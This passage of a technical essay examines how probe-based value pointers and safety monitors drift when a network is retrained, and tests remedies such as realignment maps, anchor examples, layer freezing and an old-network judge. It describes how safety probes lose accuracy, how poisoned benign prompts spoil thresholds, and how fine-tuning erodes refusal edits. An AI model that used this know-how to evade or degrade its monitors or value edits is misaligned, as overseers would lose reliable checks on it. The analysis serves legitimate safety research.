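A map can restore the ranking and still leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim fitted ridge and Procrustes maps on their stored benign prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. The AUC held up in every case by their criterion, but none of the probes had been stale to begin with. The false-positive rate held up less well. Each row of this table covers nine cases and shows how many had a false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5. The first column compares the rate with its value before the update, and the others compare it with the 1% target.

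| Updates | No repair | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier batch | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Later batch | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| The researchers' own fine-tunes | – | 9 | 3 |

In the later batch, most thresholds were nearly right until the engineers applied the ridge map. Shrinkage is a plausible cause of the error. If the map predicts 80% of the variance in the old scores, the predicted scores of non-examples have a standard deviation of √0.8, or 0.89, instead of 1. A threshold of 2.33 is then 2.61 standard deviations above the average, so only 0.46% of non-examples reach it instead of 1%.

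Setting a new threshold on the stored benign prompts took less effort than using a map and worked better, since it had returned the false-positive rate to its target in the earlier batch. Shire and Kim also cite an anonymous submission, *The base case*, which found that such a reset works only if the benign inputs come from the same population as those used to set the old threshold. Maps were more resistant to sabotage, however. Adding high-scoring harmful prompts to the stored set, up to 1% of it, changed the false-positive rate after realignment with a map by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests, whereas the same share of bad prompts had ruined the reset threshold. Engineers could use a map to restore a damaged ranking and then set a new threshold, if they protected the prompts used to set it.

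Shrinking the flourishing scores to 0.89 of their former spread would give flourishing slightly less weight against the system's other values in its choices. That weight would fall much further if the engineers applied one such map after another.

### Chains of maps

A system that keeps learning needs a translation after every round, and the simplest approach is to translate the latest pointer each time. If each of ten ridge maps multiplied the spread of the scores by √0.8, the final spread would be 0.8⁵ of the original, or about a third. A chain of rotations avoids this shrinkage because it is itself a rotation, but errors in direction can still accumulate.

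Alpman and Altun compared chains of two rotations, from one model to a second and then to a third, with a direct translation from the first model to the third. Counting only the AUC above 0.5, the typical chain kept between 95.7% and 99.9% of the direct result, depending on the task, but the worst kept only 47%. If each translation in a longer chain kept 99% of the AUC above 0.5, a pointer that started with an AUC of 0.95 would fall to 0.66 after 100 translations.

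The alternative is to fit every map directly to the original network. This requires only the stored inputs and the vectors they produced on the day of the edit, not a running copy of that network. For 600 inputs at one layer with 4,096 numbers each, the vectors take up about 10 megabytes. Storing this data would suit a brain-like AGI, which would otherwise have no old version to compare with. A direct map avoids the error that accumulates across a chain of maps, but it gets harder to fit as the network changes. Eventually the network may represent distinctions that have no counterpart in the original coordinates.

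### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

A map that perfectly reproduced the old network's activity would also reproduce its mistakes. Wu and Wei fitted probes for true and false statements to versions of OLMo-3 7B saved during training. With a million labels, the error (1 minus the AUC) was 0.286 after 10,000 steps and 0.111 in the finished base model. A pointer attached early and translated faithfully would still rely on the early network's poor representation of truth, while a refitted pointer would benefit from what the network had learned since. This limitation would apply directly to Byrnes's edit, because that edit has to be made early.

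Engineers also cannot tell from unlabelled inputs whether a concept moved or its content changed. For example, the network moved the town of drugged residents from (1, 1) to (3, 1), where the flourishing lives are. No map can separate the town from those lives again, because a function returns the same output for the same input. If the stored inputs don't include the town and everything else has stayed in place, the best map changes nothing and fits perfectly, so the engineers would see no sign of trouble.

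A flexible map can also undo something the network was right to learn. Suppose instead that the network at first took the drugged town for a flourishing one and placed it at (3, 1). It then learns about the drug and moves the town to (1, 2), where the second number has come to register sedation. The stored inputs include the town, without a label. An affine map matches all three old vectors exactly:

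old first number = new first + 2 × new second − 2

old second number = 1

| Case | New vector | Old pointer, left alone | Translated pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing lives | (3, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Miserable lives | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Drugged town | (1, 2) | −1 | +1 |
| Heavily drugged town | (1, 4) | −1 | +5 |

The old pointer was still correct, but the translated one rewards sedation. In a real network, one town among thousands of inputs would hardly affect the map. The risk is greater when many related inputs change their meaning together, or when the map is flexible enough to treat each region separately.

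Fitting a rotation would have given some warning. Rotations preserve distances, and the town used to coincide with the flourishing lives but is now 2.2 units away from them. No rotation can match both, so the town would stand out as a poor fit. Engineers could send the worst-fitting inputs to reviewers, but harmless stretching would cause false alarms, and a rotation would still miss a town that is not among the stored inputs.

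Unlabelled scores have a similar limit. Shire and Kim cite a third anonymous submission, *Rankings survive, scales drift*, which shows that no correction computed only from unlabelled scores can give accurate probabilities after every possible update. Suppose half the inputs score 1 after an update and half score 0. Of the inputs that score 1, nine in ten might be real examples of the concept, or only six in ten. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can give the right probability in both.

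The old pointer cannot be translated if the new network has completely lost the content it pointed to. Dingeto trained networks so that their activity moved closer to what a second network could reconstruct from a written description of that activity. The networks predicted text as well as before, but newly fitted probes could no longer detect the details that the old probes had detected, and no realignment map could recover those details.

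A translation can also succeed while the network changes how it uses the concept. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base models and their finished versions with almost no loss when applied to the text itself. On average, the separation between the two authorship groups fell by at most 0.15 standard deviations compared with a probe trained on the target version. However, the activity changed at the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. A pointer attached to the text would therefore pass every test of its translation, even if the network had begun to produce different answers from the same information.

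## Can fixed anchor examples replace fixed coordinates?

Engineers who rely on a realignment map have to fit a new one after every round of training. They could avoid this by storing the pointer in a form that doesn't depend on the coordinates. If a mapmaker rotates the grid on a map, a town's grid reference changes but its distances from other towns do not. In a network, anchor examples would play the role of the other towns. These are stored inputs that serve as fixed references, and unlike the stored examples used for refitting, they need no labels.

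Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, turned this idea into a method. They run k anchors a₁ to aₖ through the network and describe any other input x by the cosine of its angle with each anchor:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₖ)))

This list is the relative representation of x. A pointer can use it in place of the activation vector, computing s = w·r(x) + b with one weight per anchor. After an update, the engineers keep w and b and run the anchors through the new network. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that the method depends on a correspondence between the two networks. Here, that means the same anchors must pass through both.

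Suppose the toy network has three anchors: a recipe at (1, 0), a weather report at (0, 1) and a tax form at (−1, 1). Flourishing lives are at (3, 1) and miserable ones at (1, 1), as before. The pointer w = (3.16, −3.16, 0) with b = −1 gives flourishing lives +1 and miserable ones −1. The table lists the cosines with the three anchors, in that order.

| Change to every vector, anchors included | Flourishing: cosines | Score | Miserable: cosines | Score |
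|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, a rotation, or doubling every number | 0.95, 0.32, −0.45 | +1 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | −1 |
| Adding 2 to the first number | 0.98, 0.96, 0.83 | −0.95 | 0.95, 0.99, 0.89 | −1.13 |
| Tripling the second number | 0.71, 0.71, 0.45 | −1 | 0.32, 0.95, 0.80 | −3 |

A rotation or a uniform rescaling has no effect because it preserves angles. The shift makes all the vectors point in similar directions, so the two kinds of life get almost the same score. The uneven stretch gives flourishing lives the score that miserable ones used to have.

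Moschella and colleagues assume that retraining preserves angles and that the network's own normalization keeps the activations centred. The assumption about angles held fairly well for two separately trained sets of word vectors. With 300 anchors, a word's relative representations in the two sets had an average cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.01 for the raw vectors. The assumption is less reliable for language models in general, since Dingeto's rotations recovered only about half of the lost probe accuracy.

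Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replaced the cosine with a measure that shifts and stretches do not affect:

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Here x and a are activation vectors, μ is the network's average activation, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations vary in each direction. If training changes every x to Ax + c, the average becomes Aμ + c and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The new similarity is

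(x − μ)ᵀAᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

so A and c cancel. The researchers tested four small language models by using a sentence's relative representation in one to find the same sentence in another. Randomly chosen anchors with cosines found it at most 10% of the time, while the new measure with learned anchors found it 82% to 96% of the time. It needed the better anchors, though. With random ones, it often did worse than cosines in their image tests.

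When the pointer is used as a goal, cosines prevent a planner from gaining without limit by moving along an irrelevant direction. In the toy network, no plan can score above +3.5 with the anchored pointer, however far it goes, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The drawback is that the pointer ignores length. If a longer vector in the same direction meant a more flourishing life, the system would not score it any higher.

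### Moving a probe between models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, built monitors this way. Their "global anchored" probe joins the activation vectors from all the layers of a model into one long vector:

g(x) = (h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_L₋₁(x))

It then measures the angle between g(x) and g(a) for each anchor a and feeds these angles to a linear probe. The list of angles has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model also fits a model with more layers or longer vectors, and nobody has to choose a layer.

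They used 300 anchors for most tasks and 600 for safety. For each target model, they picked the source probe that had worked best on the other models and applied it unchanged. The last column below is (AUC after the move − 0.5) / (AUC of a probe trained on the target − 0.5).

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the target | Moved from another model | Share of above-chance AUC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
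| The model's own answer to a trivia question | 0.995–1.000 | 0.983–0.999 | 99.1% |
| The correct answer to a trivia question | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Whether a mathematical solution will turn out correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |

Anchors clearly help probes transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have vectors of the same length and the same number of layers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can be used on the other without any adjustment. On the trivia tasks, ordinary probes averaged an AUC of 0.48 after transfer, slightly worse than guessing, while anchored probes averaged 0.94.

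Moving the probes reduced their detection rate at 10% false alarms more than it reduced their AUC. Moved probes caught 64% of unsafe replies on one safety dataset and 53% on the other, compared with 82% and 66% for probes trained on the target.

An independent test by Alpman and Altun was less favourable. On their 30 pairs of models, the global construction reached a typical AUC of 0.71 over four tasks, 0.11 lower than a Procrustes rotation with the same kind of probe. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe XSTest prompts, the anchored probes caught 6% of the unsafe ones, while the rotated probes caught 51%. With probes built from the difference between two averages, the figures were 41% and 81%. Part of the anchored probes' weakness comes from joining raw layers, because layers with longer vectors dominate the angle. Scaling every layer's vectors to the same length before joining them raised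 the typical AUC to 0.735.

### What happens when one model is retrained

Bakker and Louizos also ran a test closer to Byrnes's situation, in which the model stays the same but learns more. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to separate the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones. In each of three random splits, 315 prompts trained the probes and also served as the anchors, and the remaining 135 tested them. All the probes used activations from the last token of the prompt at six layers. There were three kinds:

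- a standard probe at each layer, using the raw activation vector;
- a local anchored probe at each layer, using the angles at that layer;
- a single global anchored probe, using the angles between vectors that join all six layers.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples from a separate dataset, using LoRA or QLoRA. Half the examples paired a safe request with its original answer, and half paired an unsafe request with a short refusal. They repeated each update three times, which, combined with the three splits, gave nine results per row. The table shows the average change in AUC. For the standard and local probes, this is also averaged over the six layers.

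| Model and update | Standard | Local anchored | Global, old anchor vectors | Global, anchors run through the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.074 | −0.042 | −0.034 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 | −0.098 | −0.071 | −0.033 | −0.058 |
| 3B, LoRA, 256 | −0.097 | −0.068 | −0.033 | −0.032 |
| 3B, LoRA, 512 | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.036 | −0.065 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 256 | −0.048 | −0.067 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
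| 7B, QLoRA, 512 | −0.058 | −0.075 | −0.012 | −0.015 |
| 7B, LoRA, 256 | −0.081 | −0.130 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| 7B, LoRA, 512 | −0.051 | −0.065 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

Duan counts a probe as stale if its score drops by at least 0.05. The standard probes became stale in seven of the eight rows, and the global probes with old anchor vectors in none. Quantization alone lowered the standard probes' scores by up to 0.036 on the smaller model and the global probes' scores by at most 0.003.

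These results are good, but they probably don't come from the property that makes anchors attractive. The third and fourth columns compare the updated model's activations with anchor vectors stored from the original model. Those vectors are fixed coordinates, so a rotation would distort the pointer's output as it does any frozen probe's. After the 37-degree rotation from the previous section, the toy pointer with old anchor vectors assigns flourishing lives a value of −1.8 instead of +1.

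Running the anchors through the updated model restores the protection against rotation. This roughly halved the local probes' losses on the larger model but made the global probes worse in six of the eight rows, and two of them became stale.

The global probe's advantage may instead come from joining six layers, since a change in one layer then matters less. The local probes, which have anchors but use only one layer, did worse than the standard probes on the larger model in every row. A standard probe on the six joined layers would have separated the effect of the anchors from the effect of joining layers, but the update test did not include one. The result also depended on a small choice in the formula, the use of angles rather than cosines. With cosines, the global probes on the smaller model lost 0.063 to 0.077 and became stale in all four rows.

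### Failures without a warning

The mathematics probe failed almost completely when it was moved to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its AUC was 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, so the information was present but the transferred probe did not detect it reliably. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, but Bakker and Louizos could not tell whether this caused the failure. The trivia probes transferred to the same model without trouble, so success with one concept does not show that another will transfer.

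Engineers without labels would want to detect such a failure from the anchors themselves. In the safety task, Bakker and Louizos checked whether the anchors had similar angles to one another in both models. Over 90 combinations of models, datasets and random seeds, this agreement had a correlation of only 0.15 with the AUC after the move, and the uncertainty interval included zero. The pointer can therefore fail even when the anchors keep nearly the same arrangement.

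Probes also transferred poorly to models that were bad at the task. A probe trained to pick out correct answers on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than chance on one with 1 billion. In the other direction, a probe trained on the small model had an AUC of 0.68 on that model and 0.95 on the large one, close to the 0.96 of a probe trained on the large model itself. This suggests that an anchored pointer can benefit from what the network learns later, which is encouraging for an edit made early in training. The evidence comes from one family of models and one kind of question.

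Poor coverage caused a milder failure. Even within the same model, probes trained on BeaverTails, a curated set of safety prompts, reached an AUC of only 0.70 on Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations. Probes trained on Toxic-chat reached 0.86 on BeaverTails. Toxic-chat inputs averaged 69 degrees from their nearest BeaverTails anchor, compared with 68 degrees in the other direction. This gap is small, and distance to the nearest anchor predicted performance only moderately well across all the tests. When the model also changed, drawing half the anchors from each dataset brought the AUCs for the two directions closer together but did not raise the average.

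### Choosing anchors for an abstract value

More anchors did not reliably help. On trivia, AUC hardly changed between 100 and 400 anchors, and in a larger test 1,000 anchors did slightly worse than 300 (0.747 against 0.768). Moschella and colleagues warn that using a single anchor, or repeating the same one, collapses the representation.

The anchors' coverage matters more than their number. Suppose the toy network has a third number that is positive for free people and negative for coerced ones. A free flourishing life is at (3, 1, 1) and an outwardly similar life under coercion is at (3, 1, −1). If the third number is zero for the recipe, the weather report and the tax form, both lives have the same angles to all three anchors, and no choice of weights can separate them. Adding a thousand recipes would not help, but adding one account of a prison sentence would, because its third number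 is negative. In a real network with vectors of 4,096 numbers, 300 anchors leave at least 3,796 independent directions at any one layer along which two vectors can differ and still have the same angles to every anchor.

Anchors for human flourishing should therefore include ordinary text as well as the contrasts that matter to it, such as freedom and coercion, or friendship and paid flattery. Moschella and colleagues compared several automatic ways of spreading anchors out and found that random choice did nearly as well. Random choice is riskier for a value, because a random sample of text may contain nothing about a rare but important case.

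Anchors close to the value also give the pointer the most information about it, but their meaning is the most likely to change as the network learns about people. An anchor such as a recipe is more stable but less informative. Svendsen and colleagues offer a partial remedy by making each anchor a weighted average of many examples. If the representations of 25 accounts of friendship shift in unrelated ways, their equally weighted average shifts about a fifth as far as one of them would. But if the network's representation of friendship in general changes, all 25 shift together and averaging doesn't reduce the shift.

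### When the network reinterprets the anchors

Suppose the network learns that the recipe's main ingredient is poisonous and moves the recipe from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The lives have not moved, but the pointer now gives flourishing lives +0.6 instead of +1 and miserable lives −0.1 instead of −1. Engineers could detect the recipe's move by measuring the angles between anchors, because the angle between the recipe and the weather report has shrunk from 90 degrees to 37. They could then drop the recipe and fit new weights for the remaining anchors.

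With hundreds of anchors, a few changes of this kind should do little harm. Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between models using only the distances among the anchors. The procedure matched only 21% correctly, but the moved probes had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 when the identities were known.

A change that affects all the anchors alike is harder to notice. Suppose they all come from old news reports, and the network learns to treat such reports as history, which turns every anchor by 37 degrees while the lives stay where they are. The angles between the anchors don't change, so the check passes. But flourishing lives now score +3, and miserable ones score +1.7, which is higher than the score flourishing lives had at the time of the edit. A system that carried out any plan with a positive score would now carry out plans that make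 people miserable.

Storing the anchors' original vectors would prevent this, because later learning could not change them, but it would also remove the protection against rotation. Engineers have to choose between stored vectors and anchors re-encoded by the current network, which adjust to rotation but also change with what the network learns about the examples.

The pointer can also go wrong when no anchor moves. When the network moves the town of drugged residents to (3, 1), the town's score under the anchored pointer changes from −1 to +1, even though the angles among the anchors stay the same. Adding the town as an anchor would reveal the move, but only someone who had already thought of the drug would add it.

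## Does freezing part of the network keep the concept in place?

Refitting, realignment maps and anchors all let the network change and then correct for the change. Engineers could instead freeze part of the network, which means leaving some weights out of training so that they stay fixed while the others change.

Suppose the pointer reads layer 16 of a network with 32 layers. The activation vector there depends only on the input x and on the first 16 layers:

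h₁₆ = f₁₆(f₁₅(… f₁(x)))

If engineers freeze all 16, the same input always produces the same h₁₆ and the same score. Coordinate drift at that layer is exactly zero, whatever the later layers learn, and so is content drift for any input that stays the same. In the toy network, a description of the drugged town would stay at (1, 1) and keep its score of −1. This follows from how the network computes, so engineers don't need a test set to establish it. But the freeze has to cover everything that feeds into h₁₆, including the vectors the network looks up for each word and the scaling factors between layers.

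Freezing other parts of the network gives weaker guarantees, or different ones:

| What stays fixed | Same input, same score? | What can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight up to the pointer's layer | Yes | The later layers |
| Weights that seem important for a behaviour | No | All other weights, including some that feed the pointer |
| Only the readout (w and b) | No | The whole network |
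| A complete copy of the old network | Yes, if the copy can read the input | The working network |

### What can go wrong above and around a frozen layer

A system that keeps learning will receive kinds of input that didn't exist when its layers were frozen. Suppose people start spending most of their time in virtual worlds. The frozen layers might put descriptions of these lives at (4, 1), because the descriptions mention many friends and adventures. The pointer would then give them +2, twice the score of an ordinary flourishing life. The pointer wouldn't have drifted, but nobody would have checked it on such lives, and the frozen layers couldn't learn what those lives are like.

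Learned activity can also get back into the frozen part. In an ordinary language model this happens only through text. If the model keeps notes and gradually comes to write "contented" where it used to write "sedated", the frozen layers will read "contented" as they always did, and the score will rise. A network with an internal memory is more exposed, because its frozen layers compute

h = F(x, m)

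where m is a memory that later layers write. Suppose F simply adds the two. A flourishing life with x = (3, 1) and an empty memory scores +1. If the later layers learn to store (−2, 0) whenever they process such a life, h becomes (1, 1) and the score falls to −1, although F and x are the same. The cortex is full of feedback of this kind, so in a brain-like AGI there may be no early part to freeze without freezing nearly everything.

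Imagined plans may bypass the frozen layers. Dreamer's simulated sequences, for example, go from one internal vector to the next without producing images, so frozen layers that process images would not be used to evaluate them.

Finally, the later layers can develop a better version of the concept. Suppose the network at first mistakes the drugged town for a flourishing one and puts it at (3, 1), then learns about the drug after the freeze. The town stays at (3, 1) in the frozen layer, but the later layers can combine that layer's output with the new information and classify the residents as not flourishing. The system would then correctly answer questions about the town and predict what the drug will do to people, but its value function would still use the frozen layer's output and give the town +1.

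Freezing therefore preserves mistaken judgments as well as correct ones, and a network edited early in training has more mistakes. In Wu and Wei's tests of OLMo-3, the probe's error fell from 29% in an early version to 11% after further training. Freezing the early version would have kept the error at 29%.

### Freezing the early layers

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested early freezing in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented biographies so that they controlled everything the model knew. They trained a small language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people.

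Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. But the model still had the knowledge, because after retraining on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Even at the end of training on the new people, the same procedure recovered 96%. Most of the loss was in the link between the questions and what the model knew, much as a pointer loses its concept in coordinate drift.

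Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping training once the model had learned the new people raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The model still got more than 99% of the new questions right. Replaying a fifth of the old data during training worked much better, raising accuracy on the old questions to 77%.

The 44% result shows the limits of freezing layers. The seven frozen layers process an old question exactly as they did before, so any new errors must come from the layers above. A pointer to the seventh layer would have kept all its scores, even though the layers above had stopped using that layer's activity properly.

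Freezing has a cost in learning ability, which *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes as inherent to the method. Zheng and colleagues measured it in four more realistic settings:

| Setting and measure | Nothing frozen | Bottom 3 layers frozen | Bottom 6 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after training on ten examples that encourage total obedience: harmful requests answered (lower is better) | 99.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
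| Eight instruction-following tasks in a row: average score | 47.4 | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Ten rounds of edited facts: success rate | 62.5% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Ten rounds of new concepts: accuracy | 36.0% | 33.7% | 30.3% |

The last three rows combine what the model remembered with what it learned. Freezing helped when the new tasks resembled things the model could already do, and hurt when they required new knowledge. Zheng and colleagues got better results on new knowledge by freezing only one or two layers, after the first round, which raised the scores in the last two rows to 70.9% and 42.2%. But a concept as abstract as human flourishing is unlikely to be readable that early in a network. Byrnes's AGI would also still have most of its learning to do, and that is when freezing three or six layers did harm.

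### Freezing the weights that seem to matter

A more selective freeze would fix only the weights that a concept or behaviour depends on. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried this with the refusal of harmful requests in Llama 2. They gave each weight W an importance score:

importance = |W × ∂L/∂W|

The score estimates how much L, the model's error on examples of proper refusals, would change if the weight were zero. The researchers froze the highest-scoring weights and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions.

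After fine-tuning on ten examples with nothing frozen, the model answered 53% of harmful requests. Freezing about half of the weights reduced this to 34%, and freezing two thirds reduced it to 23%. With 50 examples, the model answered 91% of harmful requests whether none or about half of the weights were frozen, and 85% when two thirds were frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

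Also in 2024, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reported a more hopeful result from freezing whole layers. It identified a block of middle layers that distinguish malicious requests from normal ones, and found that freezing this block during fine-tuning preserved much of the model's safety. Later work suggests that this protection depends on the training data containing few harmful examples. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze the layers where they had located refusal. Harmful training still removed refusal by changing later layers, although the freeze did help when only a few harmful examples had got into the data by accident.

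Weights that serve only one behaviour are also difficult to find. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 58% to about 35%. Zhao et al. (2025) try to reduce this overlap in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* by separating safety neurons from the ones a model needs for general work.

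*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the choice of coordinates for the weights. Suppose a layer computes one number as w·h, with w = (2, 2), and harmful requests produce h = (1, 1), so the output is 4. If engineers freeze only the first weight, training can still reduce the second to 0, which lowers the output to 2.

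Their method first rotates the coordinates to match the activity that safety examples produce. In this example, it would describe w by one coefficient along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). If engineers freeze the first coefficient, training can still change w to (3, 1) or (0, 4), but the output for harmful requests remains 4.

They compared the two approaches by fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 on another task, then scoring its unsafe behaviour (lower is better) in response to plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The score was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 when they froze the 10% of weights most relevant to safety, and 18.4 when they froze the top 50%. Freezing 10% in the rotated coordinates gave a score of 14.7.

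This comes closer to freezing a concept than freezing individual weights does, and it leaves most of the layer free to learn. But the result holds only while harmful requests keep producing h = (1, 1). If earlier layers change h to (1, 0), a layer with w = (3, 1) outputs 3 instead of 4. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that engineers must constrain weights and activations together. Wei and Kim and their colleagues measured how models behaved without tracking a fixed pointer, so their results can't show how well one would have survived.

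### An edit that stays while the behaviour returns

Freezing only the readout is the cheapest design, and the closest to Byrnes's patch, which stops the inserted desire from fading while the world model keeps learning. It gives no protection against drift in the activity below, as Duan's frozen probes showed. (The situation changes if the readout's score is part of the training signal, because training then acts on the activity it reads.)

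Engineers might still hope that an edit is safe as long as they can find it in the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested that assumption on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They found the direction for a behaviour by subtracting one group average from another, scaled it to length 1, and built the change into the weight matrices that write to the model's main stream of activity:

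W′ = W + a·d dᵀW

Here d is the direction and a is the strength of the edit. The researchers used a positive a to amplify the direction and make answers shorter, and a negative a to suppress it and stop the models from refusing harmful requests.

They then fine-tuned all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised training used about 262,000 examples of general instructions and answers, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. Reinforcement learning used prompts from a different dataset and a separate reward model that scored the replies. The table shows averages over the five models:

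| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers when asked to be brief, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised training removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusal. To find out whether it had also removed the edit, Glass and colleagues compared the change in the weights from the edit, E, with the change from fine-tuning, U:

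share reversed = −(E·U) / (E·E)

If fine-tuning exactly undoes the edit, U is −E and the share is 1. If the edit changes two weights by (−2, 0) and fine-tuning changes them by (0, 1.5), the share is 0, even though fine-tuning changed the weights three-quarters as much as the edit did.

In the 20 runs, the share averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. The highest value came from SOLAR-10.7B, which refused 60% of harmful requests before the edit, 4% after it and 62% after supervised training. More than 99% of the edit was still in that model's weights after the training, but its effect on refusals was gone.

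Glass and colleagues conclude that the models worked around the edit, but they did not find out how, or test whether the original direction still controlled the recovered refusals. The brevity edit lasted better in supervised training, keeping 73% of its effect on average, probably because little in the data favoured long answers. SOLAR, though, lost that effect completely. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it used different data and settings from supervised training, so the results don't show that the method itself is safer.

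These edits changed behaviour directly, whereas Byrnes's edit would change what a system values. But in his case too, finding the stored value intact wouldn't show that it still affects what the system does. About 260 opposing examples among 262,000 were enough to bring back most refusals. An AGI rewarded for closing customer complaints could face much more pressure than that against valuing flourishing.

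Edited facts allow a more direct test of whether freezing the place where an edit is stored helps preserve it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) inserted 100 or 1,000 false facts into Llama 2, such as the claim that a French actress's mother tongue was English. They then trained different sets of layers on new tasks.

| Layers trained | 100 facts: edits that work | 100 facts: score on new tasks | 1,000 facts: edits that work | 1,000 facts: score on new tasks |
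|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 2 | 100% | 5 |
| All | 98% | 82 | 91% | 81 |
| All except the edited layers | 72% | 81 | 60% | 72 |
| Only the edited layers | 66% | 65 | 58% | 65 |

Retraining damaged the edits more when the edited layers were frozen than when nothing was frozen, and with 1,000 facts, freezing also reduced how much the model learned. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when fewer layers can learn, each has to change more. Freezing the edited layers also couldn't guarantee that the edits would survive, because the layers feeding into them could still change.

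Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found the opposite in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. They edited facts into an early layer and froze all layers up to layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived when they froze more layers. When they trained only the layers after 40, edited facts lasted as well as facts from the model's original training. When they instead edited layer 10 and trained only five consecutive layers at a time, retention was worst with the five centred on layer 10.

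The studies used different models and editing methods, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. One difference is that Wen and Zhang's first experiment froze every layer before the edit and many of the later layers that turn the edited activity into an answer. That fits the mathematical guarantee and suggests that protecting how the network uses a concept requires freezing much more of the network than protecting where the concept is stored. Their best result came when only about a sixth of the layers could still learn.

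### Keeping the old network as a judge

Engineers can avoid the loss of learning ability by saving a complete copy of the network when they make the edit. The copy and its original pointer stay fixed, while the whole working network can be retrained. The copy then evaluates the working network's candidate plans.

The difficulty is that a plan exists as activity in the working network, in coordinates that the copy does not share. Somebody has to turn the plan into something the copy can read:

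- The working network could describe the plan in words.
- A world model that predicts what the system will see could produce a video of the expected results.
- A realignment map could carry the activity back into the old coordinates, with all the limits of such maps.

Words are the most practical choice for a language model. The reinforcement learning in Glass and colleagues' experiment already worked similarly, since one reward model scored text from all five chat models without access to their internal activity.

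But the description then becomes the weak point. The old network might put the drugged town at (3, 1) and give it +1 if the description is "every resident reports being content", but put it at (1, 1) and give it −1 if the description is "every resident takes a sedative each morning". Both descriptions are true. If the scores also train the working network, training will favour whichever description scores better.

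The copy also lacks anything the working network learned later. Suppose the plan is to add a newly discovered compound to the water supply. The copy has learned nothing about the compound's name, so its score for the plan will be close to arbitrary. But if the description says that the compound causes liver failure in one person in fifty, the copy can recognize the harm. The design therefore works best if the working network predicts consequences and the copy only evaluates them. It fails for consequences that cannot be described in terms the copy has learned, such as the plan's effects on a way of life that did not exist when engineers made the copy.

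Judging every plan this way would also be slow. A network with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, or nearly 5 trillion for a description of 300 tokens. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 operations, roughly 600 million times fewer. A planner that considers thousands of plans would probably have to choose a shortlist with a fast pointer inside the working network and send only those plans to the judge.

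The pointer could then drift and leave good plans off the shortlist, so the judge would never score them. The judge might still reject the bad plans that took their place. If the judge began to give low scores to plans that the pointer rates highly, the engineers would know that one of the two was wrong, but people would have to look at the plans to find out which.

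## Can an extra training loss keep the concept in place?

Freezing a layer protects a pointer to it but stops the layer from learning. Engineers can instead let the whole network train and make unwanted change costly. To do this they add a consistency loss, which is a penalty on change in whatever they want to preserve:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × penalty

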